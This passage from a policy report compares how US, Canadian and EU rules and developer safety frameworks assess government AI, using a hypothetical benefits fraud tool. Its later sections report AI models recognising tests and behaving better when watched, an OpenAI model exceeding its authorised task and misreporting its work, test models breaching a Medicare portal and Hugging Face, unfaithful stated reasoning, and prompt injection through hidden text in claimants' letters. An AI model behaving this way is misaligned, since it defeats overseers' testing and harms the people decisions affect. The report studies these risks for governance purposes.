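Departments also score their own systems. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum article, reported that departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about immigration systems. Benoit Deshaies, who helped to oversee the tool, acknowledged that the assessments varied in quality and suggested that technical staff without a background in law or social effects may be ill-equipped to complete one. Publication does at least let outsiders examine the answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps prioritise the recalculation of claims lists a raw score of 30 points.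 That put the model at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to the people concerned.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act has two routes into its "high-risk" category. One covers products such as machinery that already fall under EU safety law. The other depends on a system's intended purpose, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains, and applies if that purpose appears in the Act's Annex III. Many of the listed purposes belong mainly to public bodies:

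- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, and reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
- prioritising emergency calls
- assessing evidence, or the risk that someone will offend, in police work
- examining asylum, visa and residence applications
- helping judges to research and interpret facts and law
- identifying people remotely by biometrics

Annex III also covers recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, where public bodies are often the employer or operator.

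Like the United States, the EU allows exceptions. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The supplier makes this judgement and must document it. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal characteristics such as their work performance or economic situation. Software that ranks job applicants almost certainly does this, so a supplier in the EU could not use Kupor's argument to exempt it, however carefully officials reviewed the results.

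The Commission published draft guidance on these boundaries in May 2026, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes its examples of systems on each side. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

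### Pilots, secrecy and other exemptions

The American exemption for certified pilots sets no fixed limit on their size or length, and it requires agencies to let people opt in or out only "when possible". Canada's rules cover a pilot as soon as its results contribute to decisions about real clients, and they exempt only tests in a sandbox or on sample data. Canada's rule is better for claimants, because a wrongful refusal costs them the same amount of money whether or not the system is on trial. The American rule makes it easier to test a system on a small scale before committing to it, which can also prevent harm.

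Security exemptions also vary in scope. M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from the high-impact practices and leaves national security systems to other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Canada's directive also excludes national security systems, but Canada advises departments to follow every requirement that would not harm security. A department might, for example, test a secret system for bias without publishing the results. This approach is more careful, because the need for secrecy seldom justifies skipping a test, even when it justifies withholding information from the public. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

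The Canadian directive excludes some bodies for reasons unrelated to secrecy. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the statute that created the agency, or the armed forces, because they do not meet the legal definition of a department. Excluding the tax agency leaves a significant gap, since the Dutch childcare scandal happened in a tax administration.

None of these exemptions relieves a developer of its own duties. A company that sells a frontier model commercially must meet them even if an intelligence agency is one of its customers.

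### The amount of computing behind a model

According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a model meets the EU's legal test for systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its size and training data. Capabilities are hard to establish before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

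Developers can estimate compute before training starts. A compute threshold also limits how many developers the rules burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure as a reporting threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, also depend on revenue. They apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with little revenue would be exempt from those duties even if its model were as capable as any other.

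In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives a simple estimate for language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to produce the model's prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

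6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Threshold | FLOP | What applies above it | The model in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Basic duties, if the model also generates language, images or video | Above |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | Above |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | State duties, heavier for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Below |

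At the same size, the model would cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion. Data matters as much as size in this formula. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the general-purpose threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but used eleven times as much data, which puts it just above the threshold at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

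Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed used. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

### Why the thresholds age

Critics say the EU's threshold covers too many models and also misses some capable ones. In September 2025, *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, described only a few very powerful models as meeting the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. With so many models above it, the threshold no longer singles out frontier models.

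*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, which it can do without new legislation. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in October.

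Raising the training-compute threshold would leave more models with frontier capabilities outside the rules. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers (inference). *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found none that attached duties to inference compute. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

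The Commission's counting rules block some of these routes. Developers must include fine-tuning, the compute behind any existing weights they build on, and the compute used to generate private training data, even data they later discard. But when they use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, they may leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would count as 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus any compute used to generate private data. Training the larger model might have taken fifty times as much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distilled models can retain much of the larger model's performance, and recommends that regulators include inference in their measures.

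Small models may also catch up with large ones even if no developer tries to avoid the rules. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model of AI progress in which each increase in scale brings a smaller gain, so the advantage of the largest models shrinks over time. This is a forecast, and the paper stresses how fast the field is changing. If it is right, no compute threshold will separate dangerous models from ordinary ones for long. Compute would still be an easy way to decide which models to examine first, which is roughly the role *Beyond Training* gives it.

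Companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one needs stronger security and tighter controls on its release. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon would therefore trigger the safeguards even if it was trained with little compute.

These capability thresholds do not become outdated when chips get cheaper, but they depend on tests the company usually runs itself, against levels it sets. The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A compute threshold is cruder, but a model's behavior during testing cannot change how much compute was used to train it.

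Compute and capability thresholds don't depend on how a customer uses a model. If staff at an immigration agency start summarising asylum interviews with a tool they had used for meeting minutes, the model and its developer's duties stay the same. The agency, however, may now have a high-impact use, because the summaries could become a principal basis for deciding who may stay in the country. Vought's memo treats a major change of purpose as a significant modification, which can make earlier assessments misleading. But an employee may make such a change just by pasting a different document into the same window, so the agency has to know how its staff use the tool before it can apply the rule.

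## Assessment before an agency uses a system and before a developer releases a model

Before an agency deploys AI for a high-impact use, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. By then, the model's developer will usually have finished its own assessment, which covers different dangers. Suppose a benefits agency wants a frontier model to read claims and flag possible fraud for investigators to check first. OMB presumes that this use is high-impact, so the agency must follow the full procedure unless it rebuts the presumption.

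### Testing the fraud tool

Vought's memo requires agencies to plan tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and to prepare ways to reduce the risks. It sets no minimum accuracy, so each agency decides how accurate a system must be.

Accuracy is also easy to misread when fraud is rare. Say the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The tool flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and 2,970 (3%) of the 99,000 honest ones. It is right about almost 97% of all claims, but 77% of the 3,870 claims it flags are honest.

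Whether that is tolerable depends on what officials do after a flag. If they make a phone call, most honest claimants lose a few minutes. If the agency suspends payment until claimants prove their innocence, nearly 3,000 honest claimants could go without income, even though the tool is 97% accurate. A test of real-world outcomes should therefore include the officials and their procedures as well as the model.

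The agency also needs many test cases. A sample of 2,000 past claims would contain only about 20 fraudulent ones. If the tool caught 18 of them, the agency would measure a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The past decisions the agency tests against may also be wrong. If Australia's department had tested a new tool against Robodebt's records, it would have counted the tool as correct whenever the tool reproduced an unlawful debt.

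If an agency cannot inspect the vendor's model, querying the service is usually a better test than sending data to the vendor, because the agency sees the outputs itself. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust the results and cannot safely reuse the same claims, since the vendor might train on them. Vought encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained on test data. Neither method reliably shows why the model flagged a particular claim.

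### The seven parts of the impact assessment

The written assessment must cover at least seven matters:

1. Purpose: what the AI is for and what benefit the agency expects compared with its existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis.
2. Data: what data went into designing, training, testing and operating the system, whether they suit the purpose, and, where applicable, what they contain about legally protected groups.
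3. Effects on rights: the potential impact on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using AI and of not using it, and any planned safeguards.
4. Reassessment: when the agency will look again, and what it will do after a significant modification.
5. Cost: direct costs and any expected savings.
6. Independent review: the concerns of someone in the agency who took no part in development.
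7. Risk acceptance: the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The second part is the hardest to complete for a frontier model. An agency can describe its own claim files, but it cannot examine the trillions of words the model was trained on and must rely on what the developer discloses. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice promise to give customers who build on their models documentation that covers the type, source and curation of the training data and measures against bias. That would help, but an agency can learn little from a general description of web pages about whether a model handles irregular earnings correctly.

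The third part also requires agencies to consider the status quo. Human investigators have prejudices too, and an agency that fails to find fraud has less money for honest claimants. A fair assessment would compare the tool's mistakes with those of the investigators it assists.

The fifth part could bias the decision because the agency has to record its own costs and savings there, but not the two days a claimant might spend collecting payslips. Such burdens belong in the third part, where they are harder to express in dollars.

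The last two parts depend heavily on individuals. The reviewer must identify gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments, but the memo gives the reviewer no veto. OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the programme's results. In a fraud unit, that could be a manager whose superiors judge her by the money she recovers. Both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal involved savings targets, so this is a real weakness. The signature is still useful. After Robodebt, it took a Royal Commission to establish what officials had known, and a signed assessment with the reviewer's objections attached would have shortened that inquiry.

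Evidence on the quality of such assessments is scarce. The memo does not require American agencies to publish them, so outsiders have little to evaluate. Canada's published assessments vary in quality, according to one of its own officials. A document can also have every required heading and still omit an essential fact, as the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet did when it left out income averaging.

### The EU's fundamental-rights assessment

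Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar document from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from banks and insurers for certain uses. They must complete it before they first use most systems on the high-risk list. The requirement will take effect with the other postponed duties in December 2027, and would probably cover a tool whose flags lead officials to reduce or reclaim benefits.

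The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

Article 27 focuses more on the people affected than OMB's list does. An agency that has to name the groups at risk is more likely to think of casual workers before the tool starts flagging them. OMB's list includes some things Article 27 lacks, such as a cost analysis, an internal reviewer and a signature. Article 27 does not require the agency to test accuracy either, because the Act assigns that to the provider of the high-risk system, here probably the contractor that built the fraud tool.

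Neither document requires the agency to decide in advance how much harm is too much. OMB tells agencies to stop using a system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but leaves them to judge what is proper. An agency could sign its assessment whether the recorded false-flag rate was 3% or 10%.

### How the EU Code makes developers assess a model

The EU's Code of Practice does ask developers to draw such a line. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to complete a five-stage process before they put a model with systemic risk on the market.

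1. Identify the risks. The company compiles an inventory of what could go wrong, drawing on past incidents and expert advice, and writes scenarios for each systemic risk.
2. Analyse them. It tests the model with methods such as benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much the model helps human users. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable. The company compares the results with risk tiers it has already defined, including at least one tier that no model has reached.
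4. Mitigate. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards, restricts use or withdraws the model, and then begins the cycle again.
5. Report. It describes the analysis, the safeguards and any outside evaluations in a model report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

The third stage must include a safety margin. For example, a company that would refuse to release a model able to complete 60% of a set of difficult hacking tasks might set the limit at 40% in its own tests, because users could later find prompts or tools that bring out more of the model's ability. The company must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, so that it has time to prepare safeguards.

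Assessment continues between major releases. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users. They repeat the whole process if the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, or if the way AI systems integrate the model changes substantially. One benefits agency adopting the model would hardly count as such a change, even if the agency served millions of people.

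*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the four dangers that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A wrongly flagged claim is not among them, but the AI Act's legal definition of systemic risk is broader and includes effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. If hundreds of agencies built systems on one model with a hidden bias, its developer could reasonably treat that as a systemic risk.

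China's rules show that a developer's assessment can include harms to individuals. According to Zhang and colleagues, a recommended Chinese standard for generative AI services covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and violations of individual rights. Providers of public-facing services must also pass a security assessment before launch. But these rules mostly target content and security, and China also requires models to uphold "core socialist values", so its regime is a doubtful example to follow for protecting civil liberties.

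### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks are if-then commitments: if a model reaches one, then particular safeguards must follow.

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three categories that the company tracks under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for two levels, High and Critical.

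OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, so reaching the Critical threshold set conditions for release but did not prevent it.

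Assessment before release depends on deciding correctly whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can be difficult even for people with good access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, and revises its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined part of that argument. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

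METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and helps explain why such a question is hard to settle. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot settle the question themselves.

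A company can also change the consequences of crossing a threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin adds that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

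The main purpose of an if-then commitment is to commit a company to a response before it has a lucrative model ready to sell. If the company can change that response once a model reaches the threshold, the commitment is mostly a statement of intent. Flexibility still has some value, since a threshold written in 2024 may describe the wrong danger in 2026.

### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each framework on each criterion.

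Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
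| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audit and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy one another most easily. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. In risk analysis, even the highest scores were low, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier AI.

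Almost all of the frameworks share three weaknesses. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the definitions often relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". On loss of control, the companies mostly described open research problems instead of the safeguards the graders were looking for.

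Stelling and colleagues also object to phrases such as "may consider" in passages about drastic steps like pausing development. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Vague wording matters more now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, because a promise to consider something is hard to break.

The scores call for some caution. The graders assessed what companies had written, so a company could score higher or lower than its actual practices deserved. They credited the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and some of the scoring was subjective. They derived the criteria from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the co-authors. Aviation may also be too strict a comparison for such a young industry. The peer ceiling does not depend on whether that comparison is fair, however,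 because at least one competitor had already adopted each practice behind it.

### METR's review and models that recognise tests

METR looked more closely at Anthropic's argument about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included the result.

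In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

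This agreement is uncomfortable because limited capability is the part of the argument most likely to weaken with each new model, so the argument would have to rely more on alignment and monitoring over time. METR itself also described the review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

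Outside testing before a release can be even more limited. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator in that position can notice contradictions in the company's evidence but is unlikely to find problems the company didn't look for.

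All of these assessments are less reliable because models tend to recognise tests and may then behave better than they would in real use.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and their test detects such a tendency 90% of the time with no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if the model usually recognises the test and behaves safely, so that the test detects the tendency only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

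METR (2026) warned in March that this problem might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Pre-release tests can change a company's plans. In late September 2026 OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to power ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. It had improved in other respects, such as being less lazy.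 Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its task and one on telling users what it had done.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer's assessment can stop a commercially valuable product. It also shows the limits of capability thresholds. The three capabilities that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework do not include straying from a task or misreporting work, so the company seems to have relied on a separate standard for behaviour. OpenAI set that standard itself and could have decided that the model was good enough.

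Assessment before release can also come too late. Stanciuc notes that one of OpenAI's test models gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and that others breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The EU Code partly covers this problem, because signatories promise to continue developing a model, as well as to release it, only if they judge the risks acceptable. A benefits agency rarely has this problem, since a fraud tool can't suspend anyone's payments until the agency connects it to real claims.

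### What the two assessments would find in the fraud tool

The model in the benefits agency's fraud tool may have passed hundreds of tests before the agency buys the tool, and some of those tests are relevant to the agency's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers false statements, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and how a model behaves when its search tool is broken. A claimant might upload a letter with invisible text telling the model to treat the claim as genuine, or the model might report that it had checked an employer's records when it had failed to open them. An agency with a small technical team could easily overlook both problems.

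| Possible problem | Agency's impact assessment | Developer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Most flagged claimants are honest | Should find it, given enough test claims | Would miss it |
| The tool flags casual workers far more often | Could miss it, because OMB requires no comparison of groups | Would miss it |
| Past decisions used for testing were unlawful | Would probably miss it | Would miss it |
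| Hidden text in a document changes the result | Might miss it | Should find the general weakness |
| The model claims to have made checks it never made | Might miss it | Could find it, as with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| The developer updates the model after the agency's tests | Would find it only if the agency learns of the update | Would test the new version, but not on benefit claims |
| Criminals use the same model to break into agencies | Outside its scope | Would examine it |

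The problem in the second row could do the most damage. Suppose that 10,000 of the 99,000 honest claimants are casual workers, and that the tool wrongly flags 1,200 of them (12%) and 1,770 of the other 89,000 (2%). The overall rate is still 3%, so an agency that looked only at the average would not notice that casual workers were six times as likely as the others to face an investigation. Young's 2024 memo required agencies to look for disparities between demographic groups, but that might not have helped, because casual workers are not a demographic group in the usual sense. Such a check could just as easily have missed the Robodebt victims with intermittent earnings.

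The developer could not reasonably find this problem by itself. It doesn't have the agency's claim files, doesn't know the benefit rules, and may not know that the customer exists. The agency cannot tell whether the model would help someone write a computer virus, and has no need to. Each is well placed to assess its own part, but the weak point lies between them, in the contractor's prompts, the links to the claims database and the instructions to staff. Only the agency has a duty under OMB's memo to test the finished tool, and it can do so only if the contractor cooperates.

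The agency has one advantage over the developer, which is that it can test almost exactly what its tool will do by running it on live claims for a few months without acting on the results. Investigators would then check a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which were which. After checking 400 flagged claims, the agency would know the share of honest claimants among them to within about four percentage points, and it could compare casual workers with everyone else. Since the claims are real, the model has no artificial test to recognise. OpenAI has tried something similar, using a simulation of its staff's Codex traffic to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would misbehave in use, but a company cannot test everything that millions of strangers will do with a model.

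## Privacy, human review and appeal

Even a well-tested fraud tool will flag some honest claimants. They need a way to find out why, have a person review the case, and get a wrong decision changed. European law makes some of these protections rights that people can enforce in court, while American federal rules mostly direct agencies to provide them.

### What OMB asks agencies to give people

Vought's memo contains six protections for people affected by high-impact AI, and it qualifies most of them.

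| Protection | What the agency must do | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Document possible effects on the public's privacy, then monitor for breaches of privacy law | Monitoring "where feasible" |
| Trained operators | Train staff to interpret and act on the output of the particular system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Ensure oversight, intervention and accountability | "Suitable for high-impact use cases" |
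| Fail-safe | Make sure the AI has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm | "When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Review and appeal | Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts | "When appropriate" |
| Comment | Let users and the public submit feedback, and use it in decisions about the AI | "Where appropriate" |

The qualifier on fail-safes makes sense because some safety mechanisms have to act at once, and waiting for an official's approval could allow the harm they are meant to prevent.

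The qualifier "when appropriate" is harder to defend for appeals. An appeal should nearly always be appropriate when a high-impact decision affects an identifiable person, and Vought gives agencies no criteria for deciding when it isn't.

Agencies may extend an appeals process they already have, so that claimants don't have to choose between two. But the official hearing the appeal may not know that software shaped the first decision, or what kinds of mistakes the software makes. Some agencies have not documented any process. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found no information about an established appeal process for either of the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. A process might still exist, but the people affected could not learn of it from the inventory.

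### European rights to a human decision and an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law, so its claimants' protection depends on the safeguards legislators wrote into that law.

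The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an official click "approve" on every case. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. This test resembles OMB's "principal basis", but a court can decide whether the European test is met, while in the United States the agency decides for itself.

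The Court also strengthened the right to an explanation, in a case described in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC. An algorithm had rated a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company responsible cited trade secrets when she asked why. The Court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced the result.

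That is feasible for a credit score, but much harder for a language model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by adding hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but an agency that copies a model's stated reasons into a letter could still give the claimant plausible reasons that differ from the real ones.

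The AI Act adds a second right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people subject to significant adverse decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when an official makes the final decision. An agency cannot avoid it by adding an official, because human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

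Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A paper from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. The criticism is fair for fully automated decisions. But in many benefit cases an official really decides, with software's help, and there Article 86 could matter a great deal. Still, it gives people only an explanation, and they need some other law to get the decision changed.

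The right formally applies from 2 August 2026, as Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers. But the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so until then the right probably has nothing to apply to. Public authorities may have even longer for systems already in use by that date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives their deadline as August 2030. A benefits office that installs a tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might owe no explanation under Article 86 for almost three years.

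### Why a Dutch court stopped SyRI

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. Municipalities, the tax administration and benefits agencies could pool their records on the residents of a chosen area. The law let them use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education and debts.

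A central bureau replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. It then restored the names on any records the model flagged and passed those records to the social affairs inspectorate, whose analysts examined them and wrote risk reports. A report could lead an agency to investigate the person, but it imposed no penalty itself.

The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the SyRI legislation did not strike that balance.

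Secrecy was the main problem. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection, so neither the court nor the residents could verify how SyRI worked. The government also had no duty to notify residents, even when it had filed a risk report on them. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, so the model might have treated poverty or a migration background as a sign of fraud, and nobody outside the government could rule this out. The court also found too few limits on how much data the authorities could combine, and no adequate independent check beforehand.

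The court ruled against SyRI even though human analysts examined its hits. It considered that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life despite deciding nothing, and left open whether SyRI fell under Article 22 of the GDPR. Civil-society organisations and a trade union won the case by challenging the legislation itself, so no one had to prove that the system had wrongly accused them. The government did not appeal.

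An American agency could run a similar system and still follow OMB's memo. It would have to write an impact assessment, train its staff and list the system in its inventory, but it would not have to publish the indicators or notify the people it flagged.

### Whether human review works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. It concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed tool look acceptable.

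In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

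Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the mistakes. The study was small and its setting was artificial, but the Department of Veterans Affairs does use AI to help review breast exams. This is one of the 90 deployed high-impact uses in the inventory FedScoop examined.

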